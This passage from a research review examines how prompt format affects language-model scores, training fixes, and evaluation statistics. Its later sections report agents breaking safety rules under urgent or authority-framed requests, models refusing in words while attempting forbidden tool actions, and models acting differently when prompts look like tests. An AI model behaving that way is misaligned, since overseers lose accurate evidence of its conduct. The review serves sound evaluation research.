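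Smaller experiments on reasoning models also found modest effects. *AlphaOne* (2025) reports that one change of wording lowered a model's score on AMC 2023 by 2.5 points, or one problem out of 40, and another raised it by 5.0 points, or two problems. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that five paraphrased system prompts changed the MATH-500 accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning only modestly.

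These results don't prove that reasoning itself makes models robust, because these models are also newer and more accurate than the ones in FormatSpread. Ku switched off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their scores to 95.5% and 95.4%, but tested this with only one prompt. Even a full comparison with reasoning on and off would need care, because *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models often keep reasoning visibly in their answers after users switch thinking off, especially on open questions.

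*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) gave the same prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and to the R1-distilled Llama of the same size, and measured how much their outputs fluctuated when the prompt changed. The distilled model's outputs fluctuated much less on MATH (0.147 against 0.375), but only slightly less on MMLU-Pro (0.303 against 0.347) and GPQA (0.404 against 0.470). Its advantage in accuracy was also greatest on MATH, so its outputs may be steadier simply because it can solve more of the problems.

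That link between accuracy and stability predates reasoning models. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, found a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and sensitivity to small changes in the input. But adding written-out reasoning to the prompt raised both average accuracy, from 71% to 73%, and sensitivity. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), having a Qwen model reason before it answered ARC-Challenge questions also improved its accuracy, with no detectable change in its flip rate.

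Longer reasoning often makes a model more consistent when it sees the same prompt again. Li and colleagues gave each of their original prompts to a model four times and measured the share of prompts on which its choice never changed. With more reasoning, this share rose from 25% to 84% for MiniMax M3 and from 31% to 54% for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the paraphrases only at the lowest reasoning settings, so we can't tell whether more reasoning also makes models more consistent across wordings.

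Longer reasoning probably reduces format spread on problems where it makes the model more accurate. The evidence for any further benefit is weak.

### The average and the worst case

A format can leave the average unchanged while altering many individual answers. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that one template is rarely best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between the template and the question, so a wording that helped with one question hurt with another. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), keeping the options in one fixed order misstated how often the model declined to answer by only 0.21 points, but moving the options made it switch between answering and declining on 7.8% of the questions.

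Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four formats and gets 90 right in each, but misses a different ten every time. Its format spread is zero. Someone who could choose the format separately for each question could still make it fail on 40 of them. If $c_{i,f}$ is 1 when the model gets question $i$ right in format $f$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i,f} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_f c_{i,f}$$

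The left side is the score in the worst single format, 90% in this example, which FormatSpread searches for. The right side is the share of questions the model gets right in every format, here 60%. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) applies this stricter measure to the order of options and calls it worst-case accuracy.

In Ku's results, the distilled Qwen model scored about 57% in each order, original and shuffled, but answered only 42% of the questions correctly in both orders. GPT-5 answered 98.6% correctly in both, almost the same as its average score. Some of the distilled model's drop comes from random sampling, but an attacker who can try repeatedly also benefits from that randomness.

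Two orders are also a very small sample of the 120 in which five options can appear. Worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall as an evaluator tests more orders. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* found that worst-case accuracy was a smaller share of average accuracy when there were more options, and that order sensitivity compounded in tasks with several decisions in a row.

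A small spread in scores across formats is no evidence that a model can resist attacks, because the test used only equivalent prompts written in good faith. Real attackers can add false medical facts, as in some of the attacks Alkaeed describes, or instructions designed to get round a model's safety training.

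## Training and prompting methods that reduce the sensitivity

Developers can make a model less sensitive to prompt format by training it on many formats or, without retraining, by combining its answers to several prompts. Both approaches help somewhat, but the training methods worked best on the kinds of prompt used in training. In the study that best tested new tasks and wordings, a large gap remained between the best and worst prompts. None of these studies reports whether a reasoning model trained with these methods still loses accuracy when the prompt contains solved examples.

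### Merging the updates from different templates

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh tried to reduce the variability on individual questions described in the previous section. The training data were about 417,000 examples from 48 datasets for tasks such as question answering and summarising. Each dataset had several human-written templates. The models were Llama and Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so none was a reasoning model.

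At each training step, the software computes a gradient, which gives how much and in which direction to change each weight to make the right answer more likely. If a batch contains the same examples in several templates, ordinary training averages their gradients. Sadrieh found that in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates produced gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradient's size.

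Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients differently:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each template.
2. In each gradient, it sets the smallest 20% of values to zero.
3. For each weight, it adds up what is left and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
4. It averages only the values with that sign.

Suppose four templates give a weight the values +0.6, +0.3, −0.4 and +0.02, and step 2 removes the last one. The remaining values sum to +0.5, which is positive, so the method averages only the positive values, 0.6 and 0.3, and gets 0.45. An ordinary average of all four values would be 0.13. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes a random 20% of the values and scales up the rest.

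The objective is still to predict the reference answer, and it doesn't directly reward a model for answering the same way in every template. Consistency is supposed to follow from updates that work for most templates.

Sadrieh tested the models on 11 datasets, with their own templates, from task types absent from training. The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference, from 0 to 100. The last column is the variance of a question's score (here from 0 to 1) across templates, averaged over the questions the model could answer in at least one template.

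| Model | Training | Average | Worst template | Best template | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Shuffled templates | 52.2 | 30.9 | 62.3 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 30.4 | 59.4 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Shuffled templates | 54.8 | 44.1 | 63.7 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Prompt-TIES | 54.1 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shuffled templates | 65.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 0.031 |
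| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt-TIES | 64.3 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | Shuffled templates | 59.9 | 43.4 | 71.7 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompt-TIES | 55.0 | 36.7 | 69.8 | 0.034 |

On the two small models, Prompt-TIES cut the variance roughly in half and lowered the average by 2.2 and 0.7 points. On the two larger models, it lowered the average by 1.5 and 4.9 points and reduced the variance little or not at all. Sadrieh blames LoRA, a less resource-intensive training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, which only the larger models used. That may be right, but model size and training method changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

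The halved variance also depends on the scoring. When Sadrieh compared only the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by just 8% on the small Llama model and 2% on the small Qwen model. Sadrieh argues that this kind of scoring hides sensitivity, because a deployed model has to write its answer without a list of candidates. That's fair, but it leaves open how much of the improvement comes from the models preferring the same answer more consistently. Sadrieh also checked by hand the six questions on which the ordinary model had varied most, and found that the Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer in every template on four of them. Almost any other model would have looked steadier on questions chosen this way.

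This training seems to reduce the sensitivity mostly for the formats it used. With Prompt-TIES, the small Llama model's best and worst scores were 7 points apart on new questions from the training datasets in familiar templates. On new tasks with new templates, the gap was 15 points, or 29 after adding templates that expect the answer in different words. The tasks changed along with the templates, so unfamiliar wording may not explain all of the increase.

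Training on more templates improved the worst-template score more than merging gradients did. With ordinary shuffled training, the small Llama model's worst-template score rose from 27.4 with one template per dataset to 37.5 with all templates. Each multi-template run took six to ten hours, on one H100 GPU for a small model and four for a larger one. Prompt-TIES also has to store a gradient for every template, which multiplies the memory used for gradients.

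### Rewarding consistency directly

An alternative is to add a penalty for inconsistency to the training objective. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested two such methods on the same four models. PPCL penalises differences between the answer probabilities a model gives under different templates. CoIN makes the model's internal states more similar for the same question in different templates, and less similar for different questions.

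Neither CoIN nor PPCL was reliably better than mixing templates. CoIN separated questions well when the reference answer followed the prompt, as it does in training, but had little or no advantage when the model saw the prompt alone. PPCL made the Llama models more consistent than any other method did on familiar tasks, but not on new ones. The gap between the best and worst templates remained large with every method tested, at 40–57% of performance.

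Training on one template doesn't always tie a model to it, though. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), models learned from a single prompt wording to produce random numbers that follow a stated probability distribution. The improvement held under every rewording tested, including one that put the parameters in a data structure and one that began with a remark about the weather. Rewording barely affected the larger models, while the smallest Qwen models were the most sensitive. These were mild changes to one narrow task, so the result doesn't contradict the much larger gaps in Sadrieh's tests.

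### The same question in four forms

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, varied the type of question. The baker's question from the first section would become:

```
Multiple choice:  How many rolls are left?  A. 12  B. 17  C. 31  D. 48
True or false:    The baker has 17 rolls left.
Fill in:          The baker has ____ rolls left.
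Open:             How many rolls does the baker have left?
```

These are bigger changes than a new separator or synonym. As with the art history questions in *EduArt*, some of the inconsistency comes from a difference in difficulty, because guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right.

The team started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They used four language models to filter out questions that don't work without their options, such as "which of the following is false", and then to rewrite and review the rest. That left 11,842 questions, each in four forms with three wordings per form. Training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers.

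A model "solves" a form if it gets at least two of the three wordings right. The team then counted the questions a model solved in at least one form and in all four. These are the results for GLM4-9B, an ordinary open model:

| Training | At least one form | All four forms | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
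| 30% of questions in all forms | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Every question in all forms | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |

The second and third rows used the same amount of training data, so the difference between their results comes from the variety of forms. For the third row, the team chose the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between forms. On Llama 3.1 8B, choosing questions at random worked slightly better.

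Some of the rise in the third column comes from the model getting better at the hardest form, since it can't solve all four without solving that one. But consistency improved too. When GLM4-9B solved the fill-in form of a question, it also solved the other three forms 49% of the time before training and 60% after full training. Even the fully trained model failed at least one form on almost four fifths of the questions it could solve in some form. The untrained 32-billion-parameter version did better, solving all four forms of 28.9% of the questions it could solve in some form.

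The test provides little evidence about new forms, because full training included all four. The closest evidence is discouraging, since training on multiple choice alone raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but lowered fill-in accuracy from 24.8% to 22.6%. On BBH, the set of difficult reasoning tasks, full training raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any form, and those forms were also included in training. A direct test would be to train on three forms and test on the fourth.

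Full training needs four times as much data as multiple choice alone, and the 30% version needs 1.9 times as much. The rewriting and reviewing also cost money.

### Varied prompts in reinforcement learning

The methods described so far use supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning is closer to how R1 learned. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 8,523 mathematics problems, giving each problem a random template from a pool of 13 or 35. Some templates require tags around the reasoning, others require a separate check of the answer, and each has its own format reward. All the replies in a group share a template, so GRPO, the training algorithm used for R1, can still compare them fairly.

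The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model averaged 58.2% on five benchmarks after mixed-template training, compared with 52.8% after ordinary GRPO. The team reports the best checkpoint from training, selected using the same benchmarks, and the mixed-template runs had more chances to produce a good one because they lasted longer. Without the format rewards, the model they examined largely ignored the templates and wrote in its usual style. A run took between 1.5 and 4 days on eight GPUs, and long enough training could still make a model collapse.

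After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was about equally accurate with different templates. But the team ran that test to rule out that a single training template caused the gains, so they presumably tested the templates used in training. None of the four kinds of template the team describes contains solved examples, so the study doesn't address DeepSeek's warning either.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa et al., 2026) puts solved examples into the training prompts to improve exploration, not to make the model robust to examples. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if every sampled reply fails, which happens often when a small model can't yet do the task. Examples in the prompt make the model more likely to find a few correct replies, which training can then reinforce.

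At step $t$ of $T$, the method adds two examples to a question's prompt, as earlier exchanges in a chat, with probability

$$p_t = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t-1}{T-1}\right)$$

Half the questions include examples when training starts, about a quarter do halfway through, and none do by the end. The rewards don't change. For each of five tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, the examples came from a bank of 20 solved problems with reasoning written by GPT-5.2. For Q, a terse programming language used in finance, the bank held 50 verified programs without reasoning.

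These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-3B, and for a 7-billion-parameter model on Q:

| Task | Untrained, no examples | Untrained, with examples | GRPO | GRPO with examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 1.3% | 8.7% | 53.3% | 75.7% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 4.3% | 6.7% | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| Number patterns (ARC-1D) | 4.7% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| Matrix operations | 1.3% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
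| Spelling backwards | 4.3% | 4.0% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Q programming | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 26.3% |

Across the five puzzles and two models (the other was Llama 3.2 3B), the gains over ordinary GRPO ranged from 1.3 to 22.3 points. On Q, the model wrote valid code slightly less often than after ordinary GRPO (80.9% against 89.1%) but solved five times as many problems. The method doesn't always help. With RLOO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, it raised the score on sorting words from 20.3% to 67.3% but lowered the score on matrix operations from 8.7% to 1.7%. On the number patterns, starting with examples on every question led to a success rate of 23%, compared with 26% for no examples.

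Agashe and colleagues tested the trained models only without examples in the prompt, so their results don't show whether the training changed the effect of examples. Training with examples might make them less harmful, but the examples are gone by the end of training. Testing this by running the existing models again with two examples in the prompt would take little compute. The training used four graphics processors, and the finished model needs no extra text in its prompts.

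### Leaving the weights alone

The simplest method that requires no training is to ask the same question in several wordings and combine the answers, for example by a vote. The model in the previous section's example answers 100 questions in four formats and misses a different ten in each. Every question gets at least three right answers out of four, so a vote would score 100%. If the model missed the same ten in every format, the vote would still score 90%. Sadrieh found that different templates tend to fail on different questions, which suggests that voting should often help.

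Averaging over rephrased prompts can also make a model's confidence more accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested robot-control models with 20 rephrasings of each instruction. Averaging over the rephrasings brought the confidence of one model, OpenVLA, closer to its actual success rate on all three sets of tasks, and using more rephrasings generally brought it closer still.

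Using several wordings of each question requires a separate answer for each wording. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per answer, five wordings take 50,000. The model itself remains as sensitive as before, so the problem returns when someone sends it a single prompt.

Other methods adjust the model's output. Sadrieh describes one that first sends a prompt with an empty input such as "N/A", to see which answers the model favours regardless of the question, and then corrects for that bias. Developers have to repeat this for each new setting. Lu and colleagues, who linked sensitivity to low accuracy in 2023, also tried subtracting a penalty for sensitivity from each candidate token's probability:

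$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\alpha P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)s\big]$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. The penalty helped most with the plainest prompt, but it requires running the model several times. Insight-to-Solve and the prompts that ask for longer thinking also do not change the model's weights, though they aim to reduce the harm from worked examples and extra context.

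Solved examples reduce sensitivity to wording, at least in models without reasoning training. *POSIX* (2024) found that a single example made older models much less sensitive to changes in the prompt, and that a second or third added little. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests, four examples raised the untrained Qwen3 8B's average from 43.4 to 66.0, higher than training on one template (63.4) but lower than the best training on several (67.3). However, each call has to include the examples. In reasoning models, the examples that make answers more consistent across wordings might also make more of those answers wrong.

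For reasoning models, voting over answers to different wordings of a prompt should also be compared with voting over repeated answers to one wording, which raised accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A fair test would give both methods the same number of answers. If one answer to each of five wordings did no better than five answers to a single wording, the benefit would come from the extra answers rather than the varied wording.

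## What a robustness test should measure

An evaluator could separate several possible causes of the drop in performance with few-shot prompting by giving a model the same questions in eight prompts, including some with worked examples and some with filler of the same length. Similar tests matter for safety because a badly chosen prompt can make a dangerous model look incapable or an unreliable one look well behaved.

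### Eight prompts

Before adding any examples, the evaluator needs a sound baseline that uses the developer's chat template, temperature and output limit. The evaluator can quickly check whether the model roughly matches its published score, which the distilled models in Ge and colleagues' study did not. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group that includes the US, the UK and the EU, recommends this check on a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions and lists chat-template mistakes among the faults it can catch. Five questions are enough to catch a gross fault, since a model with a 73% chance of answering each correctly would miss all five only about once in 700 tries, but they are too few to distinguish a true score of 73% from one of 60%.

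The eight prompts would then be:

| Prompt | Text before the question | Compare with | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | None | | |
| Long filler | Irrelevant prose, as long as three traces | Question alone | Extra text has an effect by itself |
| Similar traces | Three similar problems with the model's own reasoning | Long filler | The content of the examples matters |
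| Dissimilar traces | Three problems on other topics with the model's own reasoning | Similar traces | Resemblance to the question matters |
| Short filler | Irrelevant prose, as long as three short solutions | Question alone | Even a little extra text has an effect |
| Short solutions | The three similar problems with textbook solutions | Short filler | The content of short examples matters |
| Earlier turns | The similar traces, moved into earlier turns of a chat | Similar traces | Delivery matters |
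| Reworded | None, but with the instructions paraphrased | Question alone | Wording matters |

The filler comes in two lengths because reasoning traces are much longer than textbook solutions. Comparing the two kinds of example directly would change both prompt length and reasoning style.

Suppose a model scores 80% on the questions alone, 76% after long filler, 72% after similar traces and 76% after dissimilar ones. Half of the 8-point drop with similar traces would then come from the extra text and half from the content of the examples. Since dissimilar traces do no more harm than filler, the content probably does harm because the examples resemble the question. If the same model scores 79% after short filler and 73% after short solutions, length explains only 1 point of the 7-point drop. If the model also reasons much more briefly after the short solutions, that would suggest it is imitating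 their brevity.

This arithmetic assumes that the effects are additive, which they may not be. Similar problems can also supply a useful method while misleading the model in other ways, and the score shows only the net effect. A ninth prompt could separate these effects by using examples that need the same method as the question but share little of its wording.

Everything else should stay the same across the prompts, including the instruction about how to write the final answer. The cap on reply length shouldn't include the prompt, or the longest prompts will leave the least room for reasoning. In the version with earlier turns, the evaluator should check that the chat template hasn't deleted the reasoning from those turns.

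To measure how the number of examples affects accuracy, the evaluator could repeat the test with short solutions using 1, 3, 8, 16 and 64 examples, each with matching filler. This would show whether accuracy falls with the first few examples and then recovers.

The template needs a separate test, with and without examples, because examples can partly make up for a missing chat template.

If the developer has released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, running the eight prompts on each would also test the effect of that training.

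### What to record

The basic results are the average score for each prompt, the worst score and the format spread. The lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance, so the evaluator should pick the worst prompt using half the questions and measure its score on the other half.

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change, so the share of questions whose result flips between two prompts also matters. But a reasoning model's answers vary even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose it gets a question right with probability $p$ under one prompt and $q$ under another. One reply to each prompt will give different results with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two replies to the same prompt will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on the prompt. Subtracting the average of those two leaves the part due to the prompt:

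$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

For example, a model might solve a problem 90% of the time when it appears alone and 50% of the time when it follows examples. Whether the answer is correct will change between the two prompts 50% of the time. It would also change between two replies to the same prompt 34% of the time, on average, so only 16 percentage points come from changing the prompt. An evaluator who draws one reply per prompt can't make this correction.

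A robustness test should count failed answer extractions separately from wrong answers. If adding examples to the prompt lowers a score from 80% to 75% while the share of replies without a readable answer rises from 1% to 6%, the examples may have changed only the format of the final answer. Reading those replies by hand would show whether they contain correct answers that the extraction missed.

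When a language model scores the replies, the wording of its instructions can also change the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared versions of a judge's instructions that were meant to be equivalent. The judge consistently rated more replies as harmful when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The study had no correct ratings to compare with, so it doesn't show which version was more accurate. Running the judge again with two or three sets of instructions takes fairly little compute, because the tested model doesn't have to answer again.

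For reasoning traces, the evaluator should record the average length, the share that reached the output limit, and the number of tokens after the first candidate answer. Reading the traces alone can miss effects that these measurements would detect. Rodionov and colleagues read traces written after long irrelevant text and found only brief remarks dismissing it and no sign that it had confused the model, even though the text made the traces much shorter.

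Fang and colleagues' overlap formula can measure copying from the examples. But solutions to similar problems share some phrases even without copying, so the evaluator should also measure the examples' overlap with traces the model wrote without seeing them, and subtract that amount.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

Each question on a 30-question AIME is worth 3.3 points, so a 3-point drop in a single run means the model missed one more question. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each on three mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The variation was largest on the two smallest tests.

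GPQA Diamond scores are noisy even though the benchmark has 198 questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists 16 scores for the 1.5B distilled Qwen model, each from a different random seed. They range from 36.1% to 46.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

An evaluator can remove some of the noise by comparing the two prompts question by question. Suppose a model answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly without examples and 148 with them, a drop of 5.1 points. Treated as two unrelated percentages, these scores give a $z$ of only about 1.2, where 1.96 is the usual 5% threshold. But suppose the evaluator also knows that the model lost 20 questions and gained 10. The other 168 had the same result both times, so they don't favour either prompt. If the examples made no difference, each of the 30 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test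 compares the imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

$$z=\frac{20-10}{\sqrt{20+10}}\approx1.83$$

This is stronger evidence than the unpaired comparison provides, but it falls short of the threshold. It isn't evidence that examples are harmless either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 10.4.

Asking each question several times reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of the model's replies, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More replies reduce only the first kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that includes both. If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, it becomes

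$$\delta\approx2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-\rho}{6}+\frac{1}{3K}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $K$ is the number of replies to each question under each prompt. The correlation $\rho$ is close to 1 when the same questions are hard under both prompts. The result, $\delta$, is the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

Miller's example compares two different models on 198 questions, with a correlation of 0.5. Ten replies per question instead of one lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (These figures are slightly too high because the example uses a variance of 1/9 where its own assumptions give 1/12. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.) Two prompts given to the same model should agree more closely about which questions are hard. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest detectable differences,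 in points, are:

| Questions | 1 reply each | 10 replies | 64 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one AIME) | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 11.8 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Real tests will differ from these figures, since difficulty is rarely spread so evenly, but a single AIME is still too small to detect a modest effect of examples, even with 64 replies per problem. Lowering the temperature is a poor shortcut because, as Miller warns, it changes the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure. It can also make distilled reasoning models loop.

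Testing more formats doesn't add independent questions. Ten versions of 198 questions produce 1,980 results, but the ten results for each question are closely related, and ignoring this makes an average look more precise than it is. Miller describes a similar problem with DROP, where many questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Format spread should also be compared with the spread expected by chance. The highest and lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve are 3.08 standard deviations apart on average. If repeated runs of one format vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten equivalent formats will show a spread of about 4.6 points by chance, and fifty will show about 6.7. Under the same assumptions as the table, four replies to each GPQA question would give a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a reported spread of 5 points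 could easily be noise.

To estimate the real effect of format, the evaluator can repeat one format several times and subtract the variances:

$$\sigma_{\text{format}}^2=s_{\text{formats}}^2-s_{\text{repeats}}^2$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across formats and 1.5 points across repeats, the format itself contributes $\sqrt{6.25-2.25}=2$ points.

Eight prompts can be paired in 28 ways, and some pairs will probably appear to differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a smaller example, with four models and six pairs. When each pair was tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive was up to 26% in theory and about 19% in a simulation. An evaluator should therefore choose the comparisons in advance. For the seven comparisons in the table of prompts, testing each at the 0.7% level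 keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%.

### A poor prompt can hide a dangerous ability

In a test of dangerous abilities, the most worrying result is a model's highest score across prompts, not its lowest as in most benchmarks. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model can solve half the tasks in a hacking test. If the model solves 42% with a plain prompt and 55% with a better one, a developer who tests only the plain prompt won't add the safeguards, even though an attacker can use the better prompt.

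Elicitation is evaluators' term for the search for a model's full ability. The techniques include better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. These gains come from all the techniques, so they don't show how much prompt format contributes. In *Structured Prompting Enables More* (2025), more structured prompts improved scores on HELM, a standard collection of benchmarks, and substantially changed HELM's conclusions.

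Searching for the best prompt creates the opposite risk, because a prompt can do well by luck on the questions used to choose it. The International Network's guidance calls reusing the same questions for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and the rest for the final score.

On GPQA Diamond, that split leaves only about 40 to 60 questions for the final score. With 50 questions and ten replies each, the smallest detectable difference rises from 4.5 to 8.9 points. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. To compare a few formats, it would make more sense to tune on 50 questions and keep 148 for the final score.

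### A safe result may depend on the form of the request

Most research on input format measures accuracy, so it doesn't directly show that safety results are equally sensitive to it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, calls this sensitivity "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, then tested it at the Korea AI Safety Institute. Kim wrote 52 harmful requests in Korean, and 52 harmless ones on related topics, for agents that could use simulated tools. Each request had a neutral form and five others, which added fixed openings such as a polite phrase or an appeal to authority. The agents were three Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off. Without tools, none of them gave a reply that the scoring program classed as unsafe. With tools, they sometimes broke safety rules. These are the shares of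 harmful requests that led to a violation, over three runs:

| Form of request | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Authority | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Urgent | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| User takes responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

An evaluator who used only neutral requests would have found no violations by the 8B model. But that result comes from only 156 attempts, and even if they were all independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true rate of almost 2%. The model also completed just 11.5% of the harmless tasks when the request was neutral, compared with 94.2% when the user took responsibility. It may have looked safe partly because it wasn't using the tools successfully.

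Urgent requests had the highest violation rate for all three models, but that doesn't prove that urgency itself was responsible, because the urgent form also included cues to skip normal checks. When Kim removed those cues, urgent requests still led to more violations than matched neutral ones, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The models also received a label naming the form of each harmful request, so the wording may not have caused all of the difference.

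Testing several forms uncovered more failures than testing one. In a follow-up with four forms, the 32B model broke the rules on 12 of the 52 harmful tasks under the form that exposed the most failures, and on 21 under at least one of the four. But using four forms gave the model four times as many chances to fail. Running the single form four times as often might have exposed failures on some of the other nine tasks, so a fair comparison would use the same number of attempts.

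Tests of agents should record their actions as well as their replies. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes refused a request in words while attempting the forbidden action with a tool. Changing the system prompt changed the rate of safe tool use by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. One system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised and another encouraged it to use tools freely, so this difference isn't format spread.

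### Prompts that look like tests

A safety test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because the prompt looks like a test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test-like prompts to resemble ordinary use, and most of the models tested behaved differently as a result. Deceptive replies became less common, falling by 29 points for Claude Opus 4.1, while GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) also found that test-like wording had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy. It mainly made the model's reasoning longer and its language more cautious.

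Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. But tests usually have a rigid layout, unlike most real requests, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's layout from its purpose using Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained in the usual way classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests, but it also classified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests when another model had rewritten them in a benchmark layout. When Devbunova trained a probe on data in which layout and purpose varied independently, this error rate fell to 7.2%.

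The second probe in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) may have learned to recognise the datasets, although the paper describes it as recovering a genuine signal of context. The conversational "test" prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark, and such lines needn't contain any hint of a test.

An evaluator can check whether a safety result depends on the test-like form of the prompts by rewriting some of them to read like real requests, while keeping the task the same. If the model's behaviour changes, its score on the original prompts is a poor guide to ordinary use, whatever the cause, so the evaluator doesn't need to settle whether the model knows it is being tested.

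Prompts are also much longer in ordinary use than in most tests. An agent may reach a decision after hours of tool output, messages and unrelated subtasks, while a benchmark usually presents the decision as an isolated question. Extra context can shorten reasoning and reduce checking, so testing the question alone may overstate how carefully a deployed agent will work. The evaluator could ask the same question after a real agent's history and after filler of the same length, as in the few-shot test.

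### What official guidance recommends

The EU's rules come closest to requiring evaluators to look for strong prompts. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", such as prompt engineering. The methods must match both what potential misusers can do and how the model is expected to be used. A skilled attacker's prompt may look nothing like an ordinary customer's, so one format will rarely meet both requirements.

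American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST AI 800-3 proposes statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and demonstrates them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond.

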